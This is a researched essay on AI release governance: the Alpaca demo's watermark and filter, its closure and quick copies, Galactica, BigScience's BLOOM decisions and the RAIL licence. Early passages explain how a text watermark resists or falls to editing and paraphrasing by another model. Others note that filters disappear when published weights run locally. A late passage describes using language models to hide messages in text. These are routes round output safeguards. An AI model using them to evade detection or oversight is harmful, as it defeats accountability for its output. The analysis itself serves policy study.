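Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on a different model, OPT-1.3B, by having it continue news articles for about 200 tokens. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, they detected 99.4% of about 500 watermarked texts. With δ at 1, they detected only 73%. The failures they examined typically involved text where the model had few likely words to choose from. In one, the model reproduced a sports interview almost word for word, and z was −1.13.

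They recorded no false alarms at these settings, but each test used only about 500 texts, too few to confirm a rate as low as three in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that z-scores produce more false alarms in practice than the theory predicts. Repetition is one possible cause. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

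Light editing does not reliably remove the watermark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a passage of 1,000 tokens, all from green lists that covered half the vocabulary. Even if someone who knew the rule changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. Rewriting the passage with another language model is a more practical attack. The researchers thought this would usually make the text worse, because they assumed the attacker had only a weaker model. They pointed out that an attacker with an equally good model would not need the watermarked one.

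A forum moderator who had the rule for detecting the watermark could use it to identify a batch of spam copied straight from the demo. The test would not show which visitor had requested the spam, and a harmless birthday message from Alpaca would score just as highly. Taori and colleagues did not explain in their announcement how outsiders would get the rule.

The Alpaca team acknowledged that people could avoid the demo's filter and watermark by using the published weights or training their own model. *BiMark* (2025) classes the watermark as an inference-time method, meaning that the program adds it while generating text. Neither the watermark nor the filter was part of the weights, so anyone with the weights could run the model without them. The team still hoped that its example would help establish "community norms", the goal that Liang and colleagues had set out in 2022.

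### When and why the demo closed

The demo probably ran for about eight days. The team wrote in its 13 March announcement that it was already hosting the demo, and The Stanford Daily dates the closure to 21 March. The Daily also says the demo closed less than a week after its release, which conflicts with those dates. The closure notice that the team added to the announcement can't resolve the conflict because it is undated. The Daily's exact date is probably more reliable than its rough count of days.

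In the notice, the team said it had mostly achieved its aim of presenting the research accessibly. It attributed the demo's closure to "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". A later copy of the project's description, kept by Ecosyste.ms, describes the demo as "suspended until further notice".

The team paid for fine-tuning once, but a demo's host must pay for processor time whenever a visitor asks a question, so a popular demo can soon cost more than the model did. Futurism reported that Alpaca's upkeep had cost more than its $600 budget but gave no figure, and Stanford's statement does not include one.

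The second reason, an inadequate filter, is ambiguous. The filter may have let harmful text through, which would be a safety reason for closing the demo, or it may have blocked too many harmless requests, which would mean only that the demo worked badly. The team did not say which it meant, or how much the filter mattered compared with the cost.

### What the press added

Several news outlets gave a third reason, hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact. AI Business' *That Was Fast* says in its headline that Stanford removed the demo "for hallucinating", but Stanford mentioned only cost and filters in its statement to the outlet. AI Business also reported that the team blamed hallucination on the model's small size. The team did not make that claim in its announcement, where it attributed Alpaca's other likely limitations to the underlying model and the training data.

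On the day they launched Alpaca, Taori and colleagues described hallucination as a common failure of the model and said that it seemed common even compared with text-davinci-003. They opened the demo knowing this and wanted visitors to report more failures. TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* nevertheless reported that the team took the demo offline after it "started having" hallucinations.

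Hallucination may still have contributed to the decision. Visitors could have found worse errors than the team expected, or the team could have expected its filter to stop convincing misinformation. The published statement doesn't confirm either possibility. Naming the wrong capital city is poor evidence that the filter failed, because the team had described the filter as a way to remove harmful content, not to check facts.

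The coverage also contains little evidence of a particular incident. Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* says there was "no word about exactly what went wrong". Futurism notes that the researchers had not given all the specifics, and its examples of Alpaca's failures come from the team's announcement. Neither outlet describes a prompt that got past the filter or a person harmed by an answer. Both also took Stanford's explanation from The Register, so their agreement does not independently confirm the cause.

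### What stayed public

Closing the demo did not affect the training examples, which, according to Willison, anyone could download as a single 21.7-megabyte file. The Stanford Daily found that more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied the project by 2 April.

Stanford's code for generating the examples also stayed online. An early copy of the project description shows that the team held back a stable version of its fine-tuning code until Hugging Face's software officially supported LLaMA. But the description listed the main settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and other people could write the code themselves.

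Eric J. Wang made his own version of Alpaca, called Alpaca-LoRA, almost immediately. The Stanford Daily reported that he published it in the last week of March, but the dates in *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), a copy of the project's files, are earlier. Wang saved the first files, including Stanford's examples, on 13 March, the day Stanford announced Alpaca. About 30 hours later he added a link to a page where people could try a trained model. By these dates, the public could use a copy of Alpaca a week before Stanford closed its demo and a month before Stanford published its own weights.

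*Alpaca-LoRA* takes its name from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Stanford's fine-tuning had taken three hours on eight A100 data-centre processors. *Alpaca-LoRA* lists a training time of under five hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It doesn't give a price, but someone who already owned the card would have paid for little more than electricity.

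Wang aimed to match the quality of text-davinci-003 but still listed evaluation as a task to do. There is therefore better evidence for how quickly he made the copy than for how good it was.

His software also weakened Meta's control over access to LLaMA. It downloaded the model from a Hugging Face account called decapoda-research, so users did not have to apply to Meta first. Wang seems to have known this was a problem, since his list also included "better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

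Replicate, a company that runs AI models in the cloud, had trained its own copy of Alpaca by 16 March. Willison (2023) noted in *16th March 2023* that following the company's instructions took a few hours on one or more A100 GPUs, which readers could rent. Later that month, Replicate published a guide to fine-tuning LLaMA with Wang's method on cheaper processors. People had also run the smallest LLaMA, on which Alpaca was based, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, although very slowly. A copy on a user's own device could run without a filter and remain available after any hosted demo closed.

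Stanford published the file for rebuilding Alpaca's weights on 13 April, 23 days after it closed the demo. A later version of Stanford's project description puts this file and the training examples under a licence that forbids commercial use. For the examples, this licence was stricter than the one in either the model card or the datasheet. Someone who had downloaded the examples earlier might never have seen the new terms.

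### Meta's Galactica demo

Four months before Alpaca, Meta had withdrawn a demo even faster. On 15 November 2022 it unveiled Galactica, a language model designed to assist scientists, and encouraged everyone to try it. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, quoting MIT Technology Review, reports that Meta took the demo down after three days of intense criticism.

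Meta's explanation was even shorter than Stanford's. In its message of 17 November, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Meta thanked people for their feedback and said the demo was paused, but gave no reason. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reported that Meta had switched Galactica off because the model produced false information. That explanation is plausible given the criticism, but, as with Alpaca, it came from the press.

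Galactica's filter was too strict and still missed the model's main fault, because it blocked sensitive topics but did nothing about errors in the answers it allowed. According to Computing, it refused requests for text on racism and AIDS, both of which scientists study, while the model produced false scientific claims on other subjects.

Meta kept Galactica available in other forms. Its message offered the models to researchers wanting to reproduce the published results, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, wrote at the end of November that anyone could still use the code. Meta and Stanford each withdrew the version that was easiest for the public to use but continued to support research on its model. This makes sense if the main danger is that casual users will believe false answers. It is a less convincing response to deliberate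 misuse, because someone planning a disinformation campaign has more reason than a casual visitor to learn to run the model.

### What closing a demo can undo

Closing the Alpaca demo stopped Stanford's servers from generating text for the public and ended the hosting costs. This mattered most to people who could not run a model themselves, but even they could try Wang's version through a page he had already linked to.

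Closing the demo could not retract text that visitors had already copied. The watermark may still have been useful for that text, because detecting it does not require the model. If Stanford had shared the detection rule, a website could still have checked old posts for Alpaca's text after 21 March. Text from Wang's version would not carry Stanford's watermark unless someone added it.

Closing the demo also hurt safety research, because the team stopped receiving visitors' reports of bad answers. Some visitors may have moved to unfiltered copies, whose users had no reason to report anything to Stanford.

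The Alpaca team published its demo, examples and recipe on the same day, so by the time it judged its filters inadequate, other people had already trained copies. A demo is a more useful check if it comes before the rest of a release, as in the staged access Liang and colleagues had recommended. The team could have run the demo for a few weeks and published the examples and recipe only once it was satisfied with what visitors found.

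The team could still have used what it learned from the demo when it decided whether to publish the weights. It published them three weeks later, in line with its earlier view that doing so added little risk. The closure notice does not mention the weights, so readers cannot tell whether the demo affected the decision.

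## How BigScience governed the making of BLOOM

Alpaca's eight creators could decide on its release among themselves, but BigScience had more than 1,200 registered participants. The project took about a year and a half to plan, train and release BLOOM. Its members divided into working groups, wrote an ethical charter and tried to make decisions by consensus. In their published accounts, they describe at length how they prepared to release the model but say little about whether to release it.

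### A supercomputer and a grant

In late 2020 Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face began talks with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that built the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that runs it. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three discussed what AI researchers could do with the machine's nearly 2,700 graphics processors, and soon settled on training a language model with around 100 billion weights. They were mainly concerned that most developers of existing models of that size trained them privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm.

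This concern about secrecy helps explain why BigScience aimed from the start to release its model publicly. If secrecy is the main danger, publishing a model is part of the remedy, so recommending that BLOOM be withheld would have meant opposing much of the reason for building it.

The project formally began in January 2021 as a request for computing time on Jean Zay. The applicants wanted people outside the richest US companies to help define, build and question a model as large as the leading ones. They emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility. GENCI awarded the grant, and BigScience held its launch event in May.

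Akiki and colleagues do not report what criteria the funder, GENCI, used, or whether it considered any risks, such as how people might misuse the model.

France restricted who could use the Jean Zay supercomputer. In an early guide to its working groups, BigScience warned that joining the engineering group would not give anyone direct access to the machine, because of "quite strong" national restrictions. Those restrictions applied to the machine's users and would not have shown whether the model was safe to publish.

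### Thirty groups and a rule of consensus

BigScience started with 10 working groups and ended with 30, because participants could propose new ones as they joined. The groups' chairs held a call every two weeks. Everyone else could follow the project through a newsletter and six project-wide events. Most discussion took place on Hugging Face's Slack workspace and in shared documents that any participant could read.

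Akiki and colleagues traced direct contributions to the published results to 365 of the registered participants. Others may have commented on drafts or only read the newsletter, since BigScience counted everyone who joined as an adviser. The figure of 1,200 is therefore a poor guide to how many people examined any particular decision.

Under the consensus rule, a group was supposed to, before moving on, address every concern from participants who were directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. The chairs had to make sure people in other groups knew when a decision that concerned them was being discussed. A member who thought the weights were too dangerous to publish could expect an answer, but the rule as Akiki and colleagues describe it did not clearly give that member a veto.

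Members could volunteer to chair a group, and the existing chairs had a say in whether to accept them. The organisation group chose between candidates by vote rather than by consensus. Wolf in particular could ask people not to become chairs, or to step down, if they were not putting in enough work. The guide put the project's practical success ahead of any individual's wish to be a chair, and included an advance apology for "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

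Several groups worked on matters that bore on the release. The guide gives their tasks as follows.

| Working group | Task |
|---|---|
| Sharing and accessibility of model and dataset | Prepare policies and an ethical framework for sharing the model, and make it easy to use |
| Bias, fairness and social impact | Standardise tests of a model's biases and risks, especially its effects on people in real use |
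| Legal and ethical scholarship | Study legal questions about data and advise the data governance group |
| Privacy | Study privacy in the data, the model and its use, and deal with personal information in the training text |
| Social impact across groups | Share knowledge between groups, propose general guidelines and raise questions for discussion |

The sharing group had the task closest to a release review. Its four chairs included Wolf and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published OpenGPT-2 in 2019 while OpenAI was withholding its own version. A third chair, Danish Contractor, co-wrote a paper on licences that restrict how people use AI. These chairs knew the arguments about release well, but at least two had already chosen openness in their own work, so they were probably more inclined to look for a responsible way to publish BLOOM than for reasons to keep it private.

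Some BigScience members had also thought about more cautious forms of release. Rishi Bommasani, who with Percy Liang and two others wrote the 2022 proposal for a release review board, belonged to the group on social impact. That group was mainly for discussion, and its task did not include approving or rejecting anything.

### The ethical charter

BigScience's members came from many countries and professions and would not all rank their values in the same order, so its charter adopted value pluralism. Akiki and colleagues use the term for the view that people can order moral values differently without treating any of them as less important. BigScience combined this with the Confucian idea of harmony, which assumes that different parties coexist and that people must judge what is right in context.

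The charter divides values into intrinsic ones, which are worth pursuing for their own sake, and extrinsic ones, which are means to something else. BigScience expected the intrinsic values to last and was willing to replace the extrinsic ones if it found better means. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints the full text, which pairs the values as shown here.

| Intrinsic value | What it meant for BigScience | Extrinsic value that serves it |
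|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Members from many countries, languages and fields | Multilingualism |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can repeat the experiments | Transparency |
| Openness | AI researchers anywhere can join, and the results are open | Accessibility |
| Responsibility | Members answer, individually and together, for the social and environmental effects of their work | None |

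Responsibility is the only intrinsic value in the BigScience charter that has no extrinsic value to serve it. The charter lists some practical measures under responsibility, such as tools for tracking the project's carbon footprint and a guide to privacy and intellectual property law, but none of them concerns deliberate misuse of the model.

The members drafted the charter in live meetings every two weeks and discussed it in writing between meetings. Akiki and colleagues recall that emotions played a part when people had to define the values they cared about. They also found it hard to get many members involved until there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revisions.

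BigScience adopted the latest version of the charter through a questionnaire, which left less room to discuss individual points but reached members who had no time for the meetings. Akiki and colleagues don't report how many people answered or what they said, so it is hard to tell how widely members supported the charter.

On the model itself, BigScience wrote in the charter that its results "will be released on an open basis, taking into account the risks". This most naturally means that BigScience had decided to publish and would let the risks influence how it did so. A cautious member could have argued that the second half allowed a delay or a narrower release if the risks proved serious. But the charter doesn't set the level of risk that would justify either, or name anyone to judge whether the model had reached it.

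Value pluralism makes this gap harder to fill. If openness and responsibility conflict and neither ranks higher, members have to settle the matter by discussion, and both sides can claim equal support from the charter. A charter could avoid this by listing results that would rule out a full release, such as finding that the model repeats private information from its training text. BigScience instead acknowledged that it could not predict every use of its work and referred readers to the licence and the model card.

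The charter gave any member who disagreed with one of its values "the right to object at appropriate times and places", but did not say what would follow from an objection. It held members accountable for complying, but set no penalty for those who did not. Pistilli and her three co-authors, all of whom chaired BigScience groups, accept that a charter is hard to enforce by itself. A company can discipline an employee who breaks its code of ethics, but in AI projects it is often hard even to establish who is responsible for what. They therefore think a charter needs both a licence, to give it legal force, and technical documents, to show what the model can do.

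### Accessibility, from charter to model card

Pistilli and colleagues use accessibility to show how the charter, licence and model card were supposed to work together. It passed through them in three steps:

1. The charter treats accessibility as a means to openness. BigScience promised its best efforts to explain its research to people outside science, especially communities that had shared data. It planned tools that people could use without writing code, translated calls for participation, and articles about the project.
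2. The licence turns accessibility into permission to copy, host, change and share the model. Because wide distribution also carries risks, BigScience balanced it with responsibility by adding a list of forbidden uses, which people who pass the model on must pass on too.
3. The model card explains BLOOM to readers who may not be specialists, including what the model is for and where it fails.

In the charter, accessibility is mainly about whether ordinary people can understand the work, while in the licence it is about whether they may use and share the model. The model card is closer to the charter's meaning. BigScience could have met most of the charter's accessibility commitments by publishing tools and clear explanations for the public while limiting the weights to approved researchers. The case for publishing the weights depends more on openness.

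Pistilli and colleagues describe a loop in which evidence about the model informs the licence and can lead a project to revise its values. But BigScience dated the licence 19 May 2022, almost seven weeks before the final training run ended, so it could not draw on tests of the finished model when writing it. If such tests revealed a new danger, BigScience had only the six days between the end of training and the release to revise the licence.

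Tracing a value through three documents helps explain why BigScience wrote them as it did. It is weaker evidence that the charter changed the outcome, because the people who wrote the documents drew the connections themselves, and many other projects have published models openly without a charter. The restrictions on use are better evidence of the charter's influence, because a group that cared only about openness would have had little reason to add them.

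### Choosing and checking the training text

BigScience's review of ROOTS, the 1.6 terabytes of text it used to train BLOOM, had a clearer effect on the result. Three of the working groups listed in its early guide dealt with governing, finding and processing data, with support from the legal and privacy groups. They did this work before training, when removing a source could still change what the model learned.

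BigScience's members decided that filtering an existing collection of web text, such as OSCAR, was inadequate for a project that aimed to be responsible and inclusive, because automatic filtering brings biases of its own and a web crawl can leave out people with little presence online. Akiki and colleagues point out that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model this way. BigScience's guide even named a similar shortcut as the minimum that chairs should deliver if nobody else in a data group was active.

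They therefore put people who knew the languages to work on the data. In *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022), an account from the month before the release, five organisers describe the main results:

- a catalogue of text sources from many regions, which language experts built from the bottom up
- tools for cleaning the text in particular languages, which the project developed with native speakers
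- a model agreement between the owners of data and the organisations that host it
- an interactive guide to the sources in the collection.

Participants built the catalogue partly at hackathons, where they listed language resources that mattered to their own work, whether or not BigScience could use them. The organisers wanted communities to benefit from the project as well as supply it with text. They were wary of "helicopter research", in which outside institutions collect material from a community and keep control of what they make from it.

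Thirty legal scholars spent a week studying the rules that applied to language models in different countries, and BigScience produced a guide for researchers who work with data about people. The privacy group planned to run its own hackathon on personal information and then deal with such information in the final training text.

The deadline kept the project moving but left these groups less time to review the data. Ideally, BigScience would have settled its rules for data first, then found sources, prepared and analysed the text, and used the analysis to improve the rules. But computing time was available only for a fixed period, so the groups had to do much of this work in parallel, which Akiki and colleagues say they managed "with more or less success".

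When BigScience wrote its early guide, it had not decided whether to open the dataset and the model to everyone or make them available only through a portal that checked researchers' identities. It eventually released the model's weights to the public, but only part of the dataset, ROOTS.

Privacy risks and agreements with the text's owners limited which parts of the text BigScience could publish, but nobody outside the project had a similar claim on the weights. People who might later be defamed with BLOOM's help had no agreement with BigScience and could not have objected in advance.

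### Who could have stopped the release

BigScience remained an informal collaboration of volunteers, hosted by Hugging Face, with no legal form of its own. The organisers considered founding a legal entity, which might have raised money and hired staff, but decided it would take too long. The informal arrangement let researchers in industry join without lengthy approval from their managers, but it also left BigScience without a board or director whose formal duty was to approve the release.

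Several groups and organisations had some influence. The last column of this table is partly a judgement, because the published accounts do not describe a procedure for refusing to release the model.

| Who | What they controlled | Could they have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|
| GENCI and IDRIS | The supercomputer | Yes, by refusing the computing time; less clearly once training was over |
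| Owners of training text | Use of their own text | No, though they could limit what BigScience published of ROOTS |
| An individual member | Their own work, and a right to object to the charter's values | No, unless others agreed |
| The sharing group | Policies for sharing the model | Perhaps, by recommending narrower access |
| Hugging Face | Staff, communication tools and the website that hosts BLOOM | Probably |

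Hugging Face had the most practical power. Akiki and colleagues report that the project's consensus method sometimes made it hard to decide things in time, and that Hugging Face often solved the problem by devoting resources to it. Two of its employees managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, doubted that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

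Hugging Face had also shown that it would restrict a model on its site, as it did with GPT-4chan only weeks before it hosted BLOOM. But an outsider had made GPT-4chan, while Hugging Face had helped start BigScience and supported it for more than a year, so Hugging Face would have found it much harder to judge BLOOM impartially.

The early guide contains the clearest sign that BigScience considered a restricted release, through a portal for approved researchers. The portal would have let the project see who was using BLOOM and refuse some applicants. The guide left the choice to a committee "in charge of this artifact" without naming its members. The published accounts do not explain how BigScience decided, but it must have rejected the portal by 19 May 2022, the date of a licence that allows anyone to pass on copies.

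The portal was a proposal to limit access to BLOOM, not to withhold it from everyone. Akiki and colleagues describe disagreements over how to define the project's values, but they don't mention any dispute over the release. This is limited evidence that members agreed, because a short retrospective by organisers may omit arguments made on Slack or in document comments. People who strongly opposed publishing large language models may also never have joined a project with that announced goal.

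BigScience could have made its decision easier to check without becoming a company or a charity. For example, the sharing group could have published a short explanation of why it preferred open weights to a portal, and named the people who would decide what to do if a late test went badly. This would have taken far less work than the catalogue of data sources, and readers could have judged the reasoning.

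### What the participants criticised

At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed the participants and received 24 replies, about 2% of the people who had registered. If only people with traced contributions replied, the response rate among that group was 7%. Those who answered were probably more involved in the project and more satisfied with it than average, so their praise is weaker evidence than their complaints.

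Most of the 24 respondents said that BigScience had achieved nearly all its goals, though not perfectly. Almost 70% expected to join a follow-up project (about 16 people, if all 24 answered the question), and nobody ruled it out. Respondents liked the openness of the community and rated communication within their own groups very highly.

Participants gave communication between groups a much lower rating. People who joined late found the many groups and channels hard to navigate. Some criticised the dominance of English in a project about multilingual technology. When asked what BigScience should do differently, most wanted somewhat more steering, the chance to join earlier and more funding.

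Weak communication between groups matters for release review because BigScience had spread its work on social effects across the whole project. If the privacy group had found that the model repeated people's phone numbers, the engineers, the people who wrote the licence and the sharing group would all have needed to hear about it quickly, and someone would have had to decide whether it justified a delay. With 30 groups and too many channels, the warning could easily have reached only some of these people.

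Most survey respondents had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics or law, and most worked mainly with other computer scientists. Some worked with philosophers, lawyers or sociologists. Akiki and colleagues suggest that how much people worked across fields depended on their group, so an ethicist may have had less influence on engineering decisions than the project's range of members implies.

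Most participants were volunteers. Without a legal entity, BigScience could not pay them or cover any costs except computing, so every task depended on people's enthusiasm and spare time. This is a particular weakness for testing and review, because a volunteer who spends the last week before a release looking for reasons to delay it may get very little of the visible credit that goes to an engineer who trains a famous model.

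Akiki and colleagues report no survey results on the charter or the decision to publish BLOOM. The survey replies therefore show how some participants experienced the collaboration, but not whether they thought it had examined the model's risks well enough.

### What BigCode changed

Hugging Face soon had a chance to use these lessons in BigCode, a follow-up project that builds language models for writing computer code. BigCode described its governance in a single document, *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), so outsiders didn't have to piece it together from a charter, several articles and a licence. BigCode differs from BigScience in these main ways.

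| Matter | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations behind it | Hugging Face as informal host | Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, under an agreement |
| Deadlocks | Hugging Face often stepped in with resources | A steering committee breaks ties as a last resort |
| People whose work is in the training data | Agreements with some owners of text | Programmers can ask to have their code left out |
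| Sharing the model | Users must pass on the licence and its restrictions | Users must also keep the model card |

The opt-out gives individuals an option that most people whose writing helped train BLOOM did not have. It is most useful before training, because deleting a program from the dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. BigCode also redacted personal data, continuing work that BigScience's privacy group had planned.

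The duty to keep the model card addresses a common problem with open releases, which is that people may publish a fine-tuned model without explaining how it differs from the original. Pistilli and colleagues note that under BigCode's licence, anyone who shares a modified model must describe the changes in a card at least as good as the original model's. This helps later users but, like the rest of the licence, takes effect only after release.

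BigCode's steering committee matters most in determining who could stop a model. When BigScience's members could not agree, they had to rely on Hugging Face and had no formal rule for when it would intervene. BigCode's members know in advance that the committee has the last word, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. But as a tie-breaker, the committee settles disputes that members bring to it. If they had all joined to publish a model, they might never ask it whether they should.

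## The BLOOM licence and whether its restrictions hold

BigScience relied mainly on BLOOM's licence to limit misuse after release. Its members first discussed a non-commercial licence but dropped it because they could not clearly define commercial use and found that other features of a use often mattered more to the risk of harm. Jernite and colleagues explained these reasons on 28 June 2022, two weeks before the release.

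Suppose a charity uses BLOOM to interpret patients' test results and a company sells a tool that uses it to summarise public documents. A non-commercial licence would allow the charity's use and forbid the company's, even though the charity's is more dangerous. A university laboratory with a corporate sponsor might not know whether its use counted as commercial.

BigScience therefore wrote its Responsible AI License (RAIL) to forbid particular uses, whether or not the user makes a profit. Members chose which uses to forbid by drawing on the prohibited uses in the model card, scientific evidence, their own opinions and the EU's draft AI Act.

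### What the licence allows and forbids

ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, dated 19 May 2022. Paragraph 2 gives users a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, adapt and distribute the model, so a company can sell a product based on BLOOM without paying BigScience. BigScience claims no rights in the text that users generate, but it holds them accountable for that text and how they use it.

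Attachment A contains the 13 restrictions, which fall into six groups.

| Concern | Number | What users may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | 1 | Use the model in any way that violates applicable law |
| Exploitation | 2 | Exploit or harm minors; manipulate vulnerable groups in a way likely to cause harm |
| Deception | 3 | Spread verifiably false information in order to harm others; produce text without disclosing that a machine wrote it; impersonate people |
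| Attacks on individuals | 2 | Produce or spread personal information that could help someone harm a person; defame or harass others |
| Discrimination | 2 | Discriminate on legally protected grounds, or because of people's social behaviour or predicted personality |
| High-stakes uses | 3 | Fully automate decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations; give medical advice; produce information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum |

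Only some of these restrictions depend on the user's purpose. Someone who carelessly publishes a false story written by BLOOM does not break the rule on false information, because that rule applies only if the user intends harm. The ban on medical advice applies whatever the user intends, even if a doctor checks every answer.

The list does not mention weapons or malicious software. Many such uses are illegal and so fall under the first restriction, but that depends on the country. The omission was common at the time. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared eight licences that restrict how people use AI, and only two covered malicious software.

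### One model passed on twice

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the licence require anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, to pass the restrictions on. Otherwise the restrictions would bind only the people who downloaded BLOOM from BigScience, and would achieve little. For example, if a university laboratory fine-tunes BLOOM to write better Swahili and shares its model with a company that adapts it to write product descriptions, the laboratory must pass the restrictions on to the company, and the company must do the same if it shares its own version.

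1. The laboratory downloads BLOOM under BigScience's licence. It can fine-tune the model for any purpose that Attachment A does not forbid.
2. The laboratory publishes its version, and the company downloads it. The laboratory must include the restrictions as an enforceable part of its own licence and notify users that they apply. It must also supply a copy of BigScience's licence, mark the files it has changed and keep the relevant copyright notices. It can otherwise set its own terms.
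3. The company sells copies of its adapted model to shops. It has the same duties as the laboratory, because its model still derives from BLOOM. It must also require the shops to comply with the restrictions.
4. A shop uses the model to write fake customer reviews. This breaks the rule on disclosing machine-written text and possibly the one on impersonation.

The company would still have these duties if it kept the model on its own servers and let shops use it over the internet, because the licence counts hosting as distribution.

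Suppose the company instead labels its model with the MIT licence, a short standard licence with no restrictions on use. The company has broken paragraph 4, but the shop may never have heard of Attachment A. BigScience could argue that the company had no power to grant rights it did not hold, and the shop could reply that it had agreed only to the MIT terms. The outcome would depend on the country and on whether the court treated the dispute as one of contract or copyright.

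BigScience also tried to cover imitation by defining a derivative to include a model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. If the Alpaca team had generated its examples with BLOOM instead of an OpenAI model, and had aimed to match BLOOM's performance, it would have had to attach the 13 restrictions to Alpaca. A breach would be hard to detect, because the imitating model need not contain any of BLOOM's weights.

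### Who could enforce it

The licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", an informal group with no legal entity. It defines the licensor as the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, but does not identify the owner. Before BigScience could sue anyone, its members would have to establish who held the rights, and some of those rights might belong to their employers. The licence also does not specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute.

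It is uncertain whether anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that terms like those in the BLOOM licence can create something close to copyright where none should exist. If a court found that nobody owns copyright in the weights, BigScience would have to rely on contract law, which is a weak basis for a claim against someone who never accepted the contract.

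A further difficulty is that the grant is irrevocable. A user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent licence, but no clause ends the copyright licence of a user who breaks Attachment A. A copyright owner could still argue that a forbidden use was never permitted, because the grant is subject to the licence's conditions. According to McDuff and colleagues, a licensor who won such a case could get damages or a court order to stop the use.

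In paragraph 7 of the licence, BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Remote restriction could work for a hosted service. Hugging Face could also block a derivative on its site, as it had done with GPT-4chan. But BigScience cannot restrict downloaded weights that someone runs offline.

No lawsuit or formal complaint over BLOOM's licence appears to be publicly known. In RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to a later version of the licence, its designers leave enforcement up to whoever releases the model. They argue that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible, but they accept that this deterrent may not be enough for an openly released model. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a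 handbook for researchers, describes enforcement mechanisms as "an active area of development".

The licence is most likely to deter companies with legal departments. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* tells the South Korean company's developers to apply the same restrictions to derivative models and to consult its open-source office before building a service, so at least one large firm has taken the licence seriously. The guide also lists a duty to provide a model card, which BLOOM's licence does not contain, so even careful readers can get the terms wrong.

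The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined the wording on redistribution, which the later version shares with BLOOM's licence. He pointed out that people who share a model must make the restrictions enforceable, but the text does not clearly require them to enforce anything. In his example, BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the licence:

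- whether he could sue the harasser himself
- whether BigScience could
- whether the company had to act against the harasser
- whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act.

The usual rules do not settle these questions. The parties to an agreement can generally enforce it, which suggests that the company could. The owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement, and that owner might be BigScience, the company or both. Mitchell thought a victim might have a claim if a court decided that the agreement was meant to benefit people like the victim. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, was making a similar argument against the television maker Vizio, as a buyer of televisions whose software came under an open-source licence.

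Mitchell said a stronger licence could require developers to enforce the restrictions against their own users and report suspected violations to the original developer. It could also give victims an explicit right to sue. He agreed with the licence's designers that a credible legal threat can deter people who can be found and held to account, but he complained that BigScience had made the threat less credible than it could have.

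The stronger terms would also have drawbacks. A small university laboratory might be unwilling to build on BLOOM if it had to take legal action against strangers who misused its version. Giving victims a right to sue would avoid this problem because it would put no new duty on the laboratory. BigScience could have added that right without founding a legal entity.

### Objections to restricting use

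A researcher in linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, objected to the licence's rule on disclosing machine-written text. The researcher, posting as murawaki, was responding to *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, in which BigScience member yjernite invited comments on Hugging Face. Murawaki explained that a language model can hide a message by choosing among natural ways to phrase a sentence. This could help people evade censorship, but only if the censor does not suspect the text, and a notice that a machine wrote it would draw attention to it.

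The researcher said existing systems were demonstrations with no practical use, but feared that the clause would threaten the whole field if it spread. The clause did spread, and McDuff and colleagues found a version of it in seven of the eight licences they compared.

BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with other members, but did not announce a change in the thread. More practically, the RAIL Initiative's guide says that people with a harmless use that falls under a restriction can ask the licensor for permission. That could work for a model released by a company, but it is unclear who could give permission for BLOOM on behalf of all the participants.

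The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' freedom to run, study, change and share software, rejects all restrictions on use. In April 2026 its licensing manager called RAILs nonfree and unethical. In *RAIL*, wxie (2026) reposted the foundation's summary, which calls any licence that denies users their freedom unethical by definition. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes two further arguments. The first is that a RAIL can leave the developer with power over users, because it does not require the developer to share the training data, settings or code that users need to control a model. The second is that restrictions can stop people from using a program for the common good.

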